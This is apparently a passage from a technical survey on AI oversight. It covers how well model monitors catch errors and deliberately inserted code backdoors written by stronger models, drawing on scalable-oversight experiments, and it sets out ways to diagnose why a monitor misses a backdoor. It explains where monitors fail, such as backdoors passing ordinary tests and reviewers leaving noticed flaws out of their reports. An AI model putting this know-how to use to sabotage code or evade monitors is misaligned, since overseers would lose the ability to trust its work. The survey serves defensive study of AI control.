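The miss rate is also hardest to measure for weak authors, because so few of their flaws work. If each author makes 100 attempts, the weak one in the table produces 10 working flaws, and the monitor misses 4 of them. The true miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. For the stronger author, with 20 misses out of 50, the range is 26% to 55%. To compare how subtle the two authors' flaws are, the tester has to keep collecting attempts from the weak author until enough of them work.

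### Stronger authors make mistakes that are harder to spot

The largest experiment of this kind used accidental errors and no code. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models each solve problems and check solutions from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 that tested college-level knowledge and 901 that required reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A checker then saw a problem and one solution, without the right answer, and reasoned in writing before judging the solution correct or incorrect.

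Weak and strong authors tend to fail on different problems, which could have skewed the comparison between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the catch rate only on problems that every author got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong solution from each author. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

Zhou and colleagues treat an accepted solution as a "positive", so their true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that a checker rejects, is the catch rate. Their true positive rate is the share of right solutions that a checker accepts, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus this rate.

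Catch rates fell substantially as authors became stronger, in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with two checkers that reason at length before answering, with a 235-billion-parameter model, and with two other prompts.

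One of their examples shows how this can happen. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. This happens if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the one it had just labeled odd, and got 100%. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o missed that two 2s make an even sum and got 25/36, but its steps were otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's.

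To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and failures to give a final answer. Wrong solutions from stronger authors contained fewer of these errors. A checker can find a contradiction without knowing how to solve the problem, but to notice a missing case, it has to think of the case itself.

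### How much of the fall comes from flagging less

False alarms also fell. Most checkers already accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and the share approached 100% with stronger authors. The checkers therefore rejected a smaller share of both correct and incorrect solutions from strong authors, which must explain some of the drop in the catch rate.

The bell-curve model can give a rough idea of how much of the drop in catch rate comes from a more lenient checker. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B had a false-alarm rate of 20% on the weaker author's solutions and 3% on the stronger author's (both figures are invented). Catching 68% at 20% false alarms implies a d′ of about 1.3, and catching 17% at 3% implies about 0.9, so the stronger author's wrong solutions would be harder to tell from right ones. But if d′ had stayed at 1.3 and only the threshold had moved, the catch rate would still have dropped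 to 28%, so 40 of the 51 points would reflect a more lenient checker. If the checker gave scores, a tester could undo that part by lowering the threshold for the stronger author's work. These checkers gave only verdicts, so the real split is unknown.

A stronger checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found that the difference between their catch rates narrowed as the author became stronger, because both did badly. On the reasoning problems, with the strongest of the three authors in that comparison, both caught fewer than half of the errors, and the smaller model caught slightly more. (GPT-4o still had the higher balanced accuracy there, because it raised fewer false alarms.)

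### Solving a problem and checking a solution

Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, a model's ability to solve problems predicted its ability to check solutions. This is useful because solving is easier to test. But the relationship depended on how hard the problems were, which they measured by the average success rate of all 15 models.

| Average success rate | How checking improved with the checker's own solving ability |
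|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Hardly at all; in mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Steadily at first, then steeply once a checker solved about 90% |

On mathematics problems with a success rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as checkers. On medium problems, the better solver was also the better checker. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and reached 75% as a checker, compared with roughly 70% for a model that solved half. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracies as checkers differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to skill at noticing subtle mistakes, which is different from skill at avoiding them.

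The plateau on hard problems occurs because checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the author's, so a checker that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct solution. In the hard group, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own working for 39.1% of the correct solutions it rejected. This method can even do worse than guessing. For example, a checker that always picks a wrong option on a three-option question rejects every correct solution. It accepts a wrong solution whenever the author picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if the author picks at random between the two. Its balanced accuracy is then (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%. Real checkers fell below 50% on the hard reasoning problems, many of which had three options.

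Harder problems mainly produced more false alarms. Catch rates showed no clear trend with difficulty, except for the two checkers that reason at length, which caught more errors on easier problems. So if a tester gives a stronger author harder tasks, as often happens in real work, false alarms may rise because of the tasks rather than the author's skill.

### What carries over from accidents to backdoors

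A stronger author makes fewer accidental errors but, if it is trying to sabotage its work, probably writes more working backdoors. Suppose the weaker author accidentally gets 50% of problems wrong and the stronger 10%, and the checker misses 32% and 83% of their errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did. Then 16% of the weaker author's solutions (50% × 32%) are undetected errors, against 8% of the stronger author's (10% × 83%). The stronger author's accepted work is still more reliable, even though the checker misses a larger share of its errors.

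Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4o to filter solutions to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Before filtering, Gemma2-27B's success rate was 10.3 points higher than that of the smaller Gemma2-9B. Among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the lead was only 2.5 points. The filter had removed more of the smaller model's errors, but the larger model stayed ahead. A deliberate saboteur's greater skill brings no such compensation, because it can raise both factors at once.

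The explanation based on surface errors also applies poorly to backdoors. A working backdoor passes the ordinary tests by definition, while a program with a careless mistake often fails them. Tests therefore remove many clumsy flaws before the monitor reads the code, including those that made weak authors so easy to catch in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The remaining programs from weak and strong authors may be more alike.

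Solving the problem and comparing answers also helps less with code than with mathematics. A wrong solution in mathematics usually ends in a wrong answer, so a checker can catch it by solving the problem. But a backdoored program gives the same results as a correct one on almost every input, so a monitor could write a perfect solution, compare the two programs on a thousand ordinary inputs and find no difference.

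An able author could choose a deliberate error for its chance of getting past a reader. That would make the effect of author strength on the miss rate larger than in Zhou and colleagues' data, where the errors were accidental. CriticGPT's training on inserted bugs carried over only partly to natural ones, which is some reason not to treat deliberate and accidental errors as interchangeable.

### The Backdoor Code game

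In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate flaws directly. They studied scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, through four games between a supervisor and an opponent. In one of these games, Backdoor Code, one model is the author and another is the monitor. Fourteen models, ranging in ability from Llama 3.2 3B to the early-2025 GPT-4o, played both roles on 225 competition-level Python problems.

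The author wins a problem only if its backdoor works and the monitor fails to identify it, so its win rate is the share of its backdoors that work multiplied by the share of those that the monitor misses. Engels and colleagues count a backdoor as identified if the majority of five separate verdicts identify it. Like averaging, this can hide a flaw that the monitor detects only occasionally. If the monitor detects a flaw in 20% of runs, the majority verdict will be right only about 6% of the time.

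The author gets up to five tries per problem, which makes strong and weak authors look closer on the first factor than they are. If each try has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. If each try has a 50% chance, it is 97%. An author five times as reliable per try therefore succeeds on only 2.4 times as many problems.

To summarise the results, Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model received one rating as an author and another as a monitor, chosen to fit the win rates between all pairs as closely as possible. If A is the author's rating and M the monitor's, then

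P(monitor wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^((A − M)/400)]

When the author and the monitor have equal ratings, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching the flaw. When the author is 400 points ahead, that chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%. An author whose success rate rises from 4% to 20%, as in the first two rows of the table near the start of this section, gains 311 points on this scale even though its flaws are no subtler.

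Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ability, which they measured using scores from Chatbot Arena. That site also uses an Elo scale, based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers. For each role, they fitted a line that could flatten at the bottom, where models are too weak to play, and at the top, where there is nothing left to gain. In Backdoor Code, the author's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the monitor's hardly changed. The author's line started lower, so weak monitors had the advantage over equally weak authors.

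The line is steep because more capable models produced working backdoors for more of the problems, not because their backdoors were harder to find. When Engels and colleagues looked at these two factors separately, they found that a monitor was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a more capable model had written it.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it isn't strong evidence that subtlety never improves. Weak authors produced fewer working backdoors, so their miss rates are less certain. The problems also differed, because a weak author presumably succeeded mostly on the easier ones. It would have been fairer to compare authors only on the problems where all of them succeeded, as Zhou and colleagues did with errors. The models were also prompted to deceive rather than trained to, and Engels and colleagues note that training might give a more realistic test.

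The monitor's flat line is also surprising, because larger models were better at spotting tampered code in OpenAI's experiments. One possible reason is that the verdict on a backdoored program decides each game. A weak monitor that flags nearly everything and a strong one that flags only real backdoors will both rarely lose, so their ratings could be similar even though their ROC curves are very different.

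Because the slopes are unequal, the capability gap alone also doesn't determine the result. Suppose, to exaggerate slightly, that an author's rating rises by two points for every Arena point and a monitor's doesn't rise at all. If both models improve by 100 Arena points, their Arena gap stays the same, but the author's rating rises by 200 points. If the author won 20% of games before, it would now win 44%. A claim about "a gap of 100 points" therefore also needs to give the strength of at least one of the models.

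### Where the 10.0% figure comes from

Engels and colleagues estimate that when the author is 400 Arena points stronger than the initial monitor, oversight in Backdoor Code succeeds 10.0% of the time. Putting 400 straight into the Elo formula gives 9%, but the similarity is a coincidence. The 400 points are a difference in general ability, which must first be converted, using the fitted lines, into a difference in skill at the game. For the other games, the same 400 points give estimates as different as 9.4% and 51.7%.

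The figure is the chance that a whole chain of checks succeeds. Engels and colleagues were studying nested oversight, in which a trusted monitor vets a somewhat stronger model, which then monitors a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances for each step. They did this for chains of 1 to 20 steps and kept the best result. In Backdoor Code, the best chain had two steps for a middle range of gaps and one step beyond that range.

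The 10.0% for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation that assumes both lines stay straight beyond the observed gaps. The weakest model scored 1103 in the Arena and the strongest 1377, so the largest gap was 274 points. Only one of the 196 pairings had that gap, and only eight had a gap of 200 or more. An author 400 points above the weakest model would score 1503, which is 126 points higher than any model in the study.

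Engels and colleagues state this assumption, but the two-factor product gives a reason to doubt it. A single check is one of the options they considered, so its chance of success is at most 10.0%, and the author would have to win at least 90% of the time. Since a win requires both a working backdoor and a miss, the monitor would have to miss at least 90% of working backdoors. Yet in the games the models played, the miss rate did not rise with the author's ability. The author's line was steep because the share of problems that yielded a working backdoor kept rising, and that share can't exceed 100%.

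Suppose the monitor misses 40% of working backdoors however strong the author is. As the author improves, its win rate levels off at 40% and the monitor's success rate at 60%. For the 10.0% estimate to hold, either the initial monitor must already miss nearly every working backdoor, or stronger authors must start writing subtler backdoors. Either could happen with models far more capable than those of early 2025, but the experiment doesn't show either.

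### Checking proofs by the strongest models

Zhou and colleagues mostly used small models as authors. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent mathematics competition problems. They discarded unsuitable solutions and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in all. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step and judged 58% correct. They counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake, even if the reasoning from there was sound.

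Twenty-nine models then served as checkers. Pandit and colleagues report the mean and the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. The figures below show the two rates for six of the checkers, calculated from those means.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
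| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

The weakest checkers accepted nearly everything. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a checker with 36 billion parameters accepted the step. Checkers differ partly in how readily they flag steps, since GPT-4.1 also rejected fewer correct steps than GPT-5. But the gap in catch rate is too large for that to explain all of it. In the bell-curve model, GPT-5's results correspond to a d′ of about 2.4 and GPT-4.1's to about 1.0.

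Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its two rates from 60% to 71%, but taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort verdicts barely changed it. Taking the majority of five verdicts in Backdoor Code may therefore have added little to the monitors' skill.

The author's strength mattered here as well. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions written by all three, and all of them caught errors most easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. The comparison is less controlled than Zhou and colleagues' because it covers only three authors and doesn't match their errors by problem. An early mistake also makes every step that depends on it wrong,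 so a checker can get credit many times for noticing one error.

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models check its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this to mean that checking is easier than solving, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the author.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. A checker that accepts every step is right about all the correct ones, so its score equals the share of steps that the author got right. To beat that share, it only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it rejects. If 58% of steps are correct and the checker rejects 5% of those, catching 7% of the wrong ones is enough:

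0.58 × 95% + 0.42 × 7% ≈ 58%

The result shows that the models could recognise some of their own errors. But each model was checking itself, so the figures in the table are a better guide to what happens when there is a capability gap. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B could not reliably catch these authors' backdoors, even if checking is easier than solving.

### Which claim each study supports

The best evidence that a monitor misses a larger share of a stronger author's flaws comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied accidental errors outside programming. Some of the effect comes from checkers flagging strong authors' work less often, and testing at fixed thresholds would show how much. For deliberate flaws in code, Engels and colleagues' results support a different claim, that a stronger author gets more backdoors through because more of its attempts work. They found no sign that the working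 backdoors were subtler, though they tested only a fairly narrow range of abilities.

These findings are compatible if the tests in Backdoor Code removed the clumsy flaws that would otherwise have made weak authors easy to catch. Measuring the catch rate for accidental bugs in programs that pass all their tests could check this. If the rate hardly depends on the author's strength, testing probably explains the difference. If it falls as the authors get stronger, the explanation must be something else, perhaps how the models in the game chose their flaws.

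*Hard2Verify* mostly supports a third claim, that a weak checker catches far less than a strong one when the author is very capable. Here the capability gap between author and checker widens because the checker is weaker. A stronger checker doesn't always help much, though. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did little better than a much smaller model on the strongest authors' errors. Someone choosing a monitor for a new author should therefore measure its catch rate on that author's code instead of predicting it from the gap.

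## How to find out why a monitor gave a backdoor a low score

A catch rate shows how often a monitor misses backdoors, but not why. A low score alone doesn't show whether the monitor misunderstood the task, failed to consider the input that triggers the flaw, or found the flaw but judged it accidental. These causes need different fixes, and using a more capable model addresses only some of them.

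To give a backdoored program a high score for the right reason, a monitor has to identify what the program should compute, trace what it does compute, see the other code the program depends on, detect the difference, judge whether the difference is deliberate, and reflect that judgment in the score. If the monitor fails at any step, the program's score stays in the same range as those of programs without backdoors. A tester can check whether a step is causing the failure by helping the monitor with that step and having it score the same programs again.

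| Step | Check | What should happen if this step was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the program should compute | Supply a correct solution | Backdoored programs score higher, and correct programs with unusual designs score lower |
| Trace what it does compute | Allow more reasoning | Backdoored programs score higher, and correct ones stay where they were |
| See the code it depends on | Supply the surrounding repository | Correct programs score lower, and backdoored ones whose flaw involves other code score higher |
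| Notice the difference | Supply an input on which the program fails | Backdoored programs jump toward the top of the scale |
| Judge whether it is deliberate | Ask separately whether the program is wrong | Backdoored and accidentally buggy programs both score high on the new question |
| Report it in the score | Ask for an explanation beside the score | The explanation names the flaw, but the score stays low |

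### Reading the change in scores

If the tester gives the monitor an input to try with each backdoored program, honest programs should come with one too. Otherwise, the monitor can treat the presence of an input as a sign of a backdoor. With paired programs, the tester can supply the input that triggers the backdoor alongside both versions. The honest version handles it correctly, so a monitor that traces the code will leave that version's score low, while a monitor that merely reacts to being given an input will raise both scores.

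A solution supplied to the monitor should be written independently of the test programs. If it is the honest version of the backdoored program, the monitor can find the flaw by comparing the two line by line, which is much easier than finding it in the backdoored program alone.

How much a monitor improves when it gets help with a step shows how often it fails at that step. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of backdoors at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 75% at the same rate when it is also given the triggering input. If the input never makes it miss a backdoor it would otherwise catch, then it catches 30/75 = 40% of the backdoors it can recognise without being given the input. It needs to be given the input to catch the other 60%.

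Sometimes no single step accounts for the misses. A monitor that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the six steps catches only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of backdoors, if the failures are independent. Giving the monitor perfect help with one step raises that to 59%.

Testing one kind of help at a time can also mislead. Suppose a monitor misses 40 backdoors because it lacks both the surrounding code and enough reasoning to trace them. If the tester supplies only one of these, the monitor will still miss all 40, and the tester may conclude that neither matters. Starting with every kind of help and then removing them one by one is safer.

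### What the program should compute

A monitor that doesn't know the right answer can try writing one before it judges. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) cites earlier work in which models judged better after writing a correct answer themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that answering first made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but made their judgements worse when it was wrong. A weak monitor should therefore gain more from a solution someone supplies than from one it writes itself.

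With code, though, even supplying a correct solution may not help much. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 324 wrong programs from programming contests and asked for an input that would make each one fail. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, succeeding on 8.6% of them. With a correct solution also supplied, o3-mini rose to 9.3% and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 5.8% to 4.6%, so the lack of a solution was evidently not the main obstacle.

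The correct solution helped more when a computer ran it. In another experiment, the models wrote programs that generated random inputs, and software searched for an input on which the wrong program disagreed with a reference program. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 4.0% of the programs when it wrote the reference itself and on 15.1% when the software used the official solution. The models' own references were often wrong, so about 30% of searches ended with a disagreement caused by an error in the reference.

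Newer models are better at finding failing inputs, at least when they reason. In *CodeHacker*'s experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 23.76% of the time with reasoning turned off and about 2.7 times as often with it on. (The programs and methods differ from those of Sinha and colleagues, so the results don't measure progress.)

### Tracing what the program does

A tester can check whether a monitor can trace a program by asking it to predict the program's output on a given input, without mentioning backdoors. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) did this with 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each model predicted the final output on an input that needed a short run and on one that needed a longer run. It also predicted the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it. The models couldn't run any code.

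| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93% | 77% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46% | 33% | 8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 92% | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82% | 44% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The small Qwen model is 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on short runs and 33 points behind on long runs. A test with a few short examples would therefore overstate how well a weak monitor can trace code. The longer inputs also differed in other ways, such as the size of the answer, so length may not explain the whole drop. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) similarly found that average success at predicting outputs fell from 72% on its simpler problems to 36% on its more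 complex ones.

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes predict a program's final output correctly without correctly following the steps in between. A tester should therefore ask for an intermediate value as well.

This check is particularly informative on the input that triggers the backdoor. If the monitor predicts the output of a correct program, it is probably relying on what the code is meant to do. If it predicts the wrong output that the backdoor produces, it can trace the program, and something else caused the low score.

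If a monitor traces code poorly, the obvious remedy is to have it reason more, but this can be expensive. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues had AI agents review changes to real software that contained known bugs. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to the maximum increased the share of bugs it found from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

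Longer reasoning can also lower the catch rate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, made a 14-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to its output. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below its starting level because the model grew more reluctant to report a vulnerability. Combining several separate answers from the same model avoided this decline. If extra reasoning lowers the scores of honest and backdoored programs alike, researchers need to adjust the threshold before they can tell whether the monitor has improved.

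### Seeing the code it depends on

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether models had done badly on vulnerability tests because they saw only isolated functions. They collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from 364 projects, together with the code each function relied on, such as the functions it called and the definitions of its data types. The functions averaged about 1,600 tokens and the added context about 13,200. The main experiment tested 13 models on 400 pairs.

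Missing context can cause a false alarm. In one example, GPT-4o read a repaired function that calls a helper function to obtain memory. This project's helper stops the whole program when it fails, but GPT-4o had not seen its code and objected that it might return an empty result, which the next line would then use. That would be a reasonable worry about the standard version of such a helper.

With isolated functions, precision was between 50% and 55% for nearly every model, about what guessing would give. In the full test with context, the largest models came close to 80%. Their catch rate, however, stayed below 50%. DeepSeek-R1 got 37% of pairs right and flagged both versions in roughly another 10%, so it caught about 47% of the vulnerable functions. Its accuracy was 67%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 13%:

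(47% + 87%) / 2 = 67%

The improvement was therefore mainly in the honest group. Context helped the models clear repaired code, but they still missed more than half of the real flaws. If a backdoor monitor behaved the same way, giving it the repository would lower honest programs' scores but leave many backdoored programs at the bottom of the scale.

Context explains only part of the improvement, because Li and colleagues also changed the prompts and the scoring. Their prompts described the type of weakness to look for and marked the relevant lines, information that a monitor in real use wouldn't have. They counted a catch only if the model's explanation identified the real cause. When a model flagged repaired code for an unrelated reason, the software prompted it to ignore that reason and look again, which removed some false alarms that an ordinary test would have counted.

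Yang and colleagues studied a more realistic setting, where agents could explore the whole repository. Agents did better on bugs visible in the change itself than on those that required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times as high. Visible bugs made up 46% of the public tasks but only 23% of the tasks from two large company repositories, where the agents did considerably worse. The smaller share of visible bugs accounted for about a fifth of the gap in performance. Access to a repository evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will find and understand the right part of it.

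*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* instead concluded that missing context was not a major reason for its judges' errors. Those judges, GPT-4 and weaker models, often misjudged code, so they may have failed at other steps before context could make a difference.

Extra context can also cause errors. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant code from automatic retrieval as a significant cause of incorrect review comments. This is a reason to test a monitor twice, once with the whole repository and once with only the relevant files, picked by hand. If the monitor does much better with the hand-picked files, its problem is finding the relevant code rather than using it.

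### Noticing the flaw

The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment left a record of every file they opened, which shows where the reviews went wrong. The benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 public tasks, each a code change that introduced a bug people later confirmed. Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%.

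Most of the misses came after the agent had opened the right file. In about 4 of every 100 runs, the agent missed the bug because it never opened that file. In another 15, it opened the file but made no comment on it, and in 24 it commented on something other than the bug or misdescribed it. Claude Opus 5, the best model, commented on the right file in 91.9% of runs and identified the bug in 75%.

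Agents spent about 75% of their turns reading and searching and only about 8% running code. In one case where running code helped, Opus 5 ran part of a video-downloading program on nine archived web pages and found that it worked on only two. The other models missed this bug.

An agent may comment on the right file without suspecting the right lines. *VIBEPASS* (2026) uses a more precise check. In one version of its test, a model knows that a program contains a bug and has to write an input that exposes it. In the other, the model must first decide whether there is a bug. If the model succeeds only when it knows about the bug, it can find the flaw but doesn't suspect the program enough to search for it.

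*VIBEPASS* also separates two ways a model can fail to write a good test. The model may choose a valid input that doesn't trigger the bug, which means it hasn't located the fault, or it may choose an input but get the expected output wrong. A tester can make the same distinction with a backdoor by first showing the monitor the triggering input, then adding the program's actual output, then adding the correct output. If the score jumps with the input alone, the monitor could trace the program but hadn't found that case. If it jumps only when the actual output is added, the monitor had failed to trace the program. If it jumps only when the correct output is added, the monitor had failed to work out what the program should compute.

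If the monitor still gives a low score after being shown both outputs, either it treated the error as an innocent mistake or its score doesn't reflect its conclusion.

### Explanations, intent and the final score

An explanation can show whether a monitor flagged a program for the right reason. Farrag also had the six small models explain why they rejected a program and propose a fix. The programs were short, and the explanations identified the planted bug in 99.5% of the correct rejections, according to other models that checked them. The proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of the correct rejections.

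Asking for more also made the models accept slightly fewer buggy programs (0.8% instead of 1.0%) but reject more correct ones. With corrected labels, false rejections rose from 3.7% to 5.9%.

The tester can record the score before asking for an explanation, so that the request doesn't affect the score. But the explanation may then only justify the score already given. Asking for a fix guards against this, because the tester can check the fix by running the repaired program on the triggering input. If the fix removes the backdoor, the monitor was able to identify the flaw, whatever score it gave.

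Explanations can also show that a monitor found the right answer and then abandoned it. Li and colleagues read the explanations for cases where DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, disagreed about repaired code. R1 was wrong in 21 of these cases and V3 in 16.

| What went wrong | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice the repair | 2 | 6 |
| Gave no real analysis | 0 | 2 |
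| Made a mistake in its reasoning | 13 | 8 |
| Reached the right answer, then reversed it | 6 | 0 |

All 37 were false alarms, but the same classification would work for missed backdoors. A monitor that overlooks the relevant code needs a different remedy from one that finds it but then rejects the right answer in its reasoning.

Some monitors notice a flaw but don't report it. Yang and colleagues' standard prompt encouraged agents to report only important findings. For bugs that human reviewers had originally caught, asking Claude Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive review raised its comments per change from 2.7 to 4.4. The share of these bugs that it identified in its top five comments rose from 70.0% to 75.5%. It read no more text than before, which suggests that it had already noticed some of the extra bugs but left them out. Opus 5, which already made nearly six comments per change, hardly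 improved. Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so the experiment didn't measure how many false alarms the longer reviews would raise on clean code.

To test whether a monitor can tell deliberate flaws from accidental ones, a tester can have it give each program separate scores for being wrong and for being wrong on purpose. Suppose the first score separates flawed programs from correct ones with an AUC of 0.90, but the second separates backdoored programs from accidentally buggy ones with an AUC of only 0.52, which is close to chance. This monitor can find flaws but can't tell whether they are deliberate. More reasoning may not help, because the code may contain no evidence of intent.

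A reader can recognise some deliberate flaws from the code alone. Sinha and colleagues found that 21 of 345 contest programs contained deliberately inserted code that gave a wrong answer on one rare input. They describe the malicious parts as "quite overt", and an expert identified and removed the programs. These examples don't test whether a reader can recognise subtle flaws.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

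Several of these factors work together in everyday use in OpenAI's automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues built it after CriticGPT, which worked on simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole repository and run code.

The monitor's instructions control how much it reports. Asking for only the most critical and certain problems gives high precision and a low catch rate, while asking for as many findings as possible does the opposite. Plotting the results for a range of instructions gives a precision–recall frontier, which shows the best catch rate available at each level of precision. GPT-5.1-Codex, which had repository access and supporting software, beat GPT-5 on both precision and catch rate.

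Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI measured the value of context by having experienced engineers judge GPT-5's reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the change itself, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it found more of the problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved both results further. The researchers tested repository access and execution together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, context mostly just reduced false alarms, possibly because their reviewer, unlike OpenAI's, couldn't investigate for itself and run the code.

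Even the full repository doesn't show what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues note that the reviewer still has to guess, and that experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that seemed wrong before finding that the reviewer was right.

The team also varied how much reasoning the reviewer could do, testing it on problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. But cutting the token budget hurt more when a model had written the code, and at every budget the reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code.

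This fits the idea that a model's mistakes take more tracing to find. Alternatively, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots, since both are the same model. Having a different model of similar strength review the same code would help tell these explanations apart.

The test set leaves out whatever the earlier reviewer missed, which may include the hardest problems, so the new reviewer gets no credit for finding them. Suppose the earlier reviewer found 60% of all the serious problems, and the new one finds 90% of those. The new reviewer's true catch rate could be from 54%, if it finds none of the problems the earlier one missed, to 94%, if it finds them all.

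In deployment, Trębacz and colleagues track how often the reviewer's comments lead the author to change the code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on model-written code.

These percentages are closer to precision than to a catch rate. They reflect precision only roughly, because an author may ignore a correct comment if the problem is minor, or act on a mistaken one if the edit is easy. More importantly, a flaw that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so the reviewer could miss twice as many flaws in model-written code without changing either percentage. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer cases in which approved changes later needed bug fixes. This is better evidence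 about misses, but a well-made backdoor might never prompt a bug report.

### What running the program adds

Two programs can have almost identical code and behave very differently on one input. A monitor that only reads the code has to infer that difference from a few lines, and a weak monitor may give both programs the same score. Running both on that input shows the difference however well the monitor can trace code, because one returns the correct answer and the other doesn't.

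But the choice of input matters. Farrag showed the six models what each program returned on the examples in its specification. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 percentage points and acceptance of buggy programs by 0.5. With corrected labels, the effect on false rejections was indistinguishable from zero. These outputs would help even less with a backdoor, since a backdoored program passes ordinary tests.

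In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues describe a tool that automatically searches for unusual inputs. It is based on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code and makes further variations of them. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a backdoor may not cause one, so ROSA looks for unexpected differences in how the program behaves on similar inputs.

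For the first minute, ROSA collects examples of the program's normal behaviour. It then fuzzes the program for hours and matches each new input to the example that took the most similar path through the code. If the two runs make different kinds of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program), ROSA reports the input. For example, a file server should react to all wrong passwords in much the same way, so a wrong password that makes it start a new program is suspicious.

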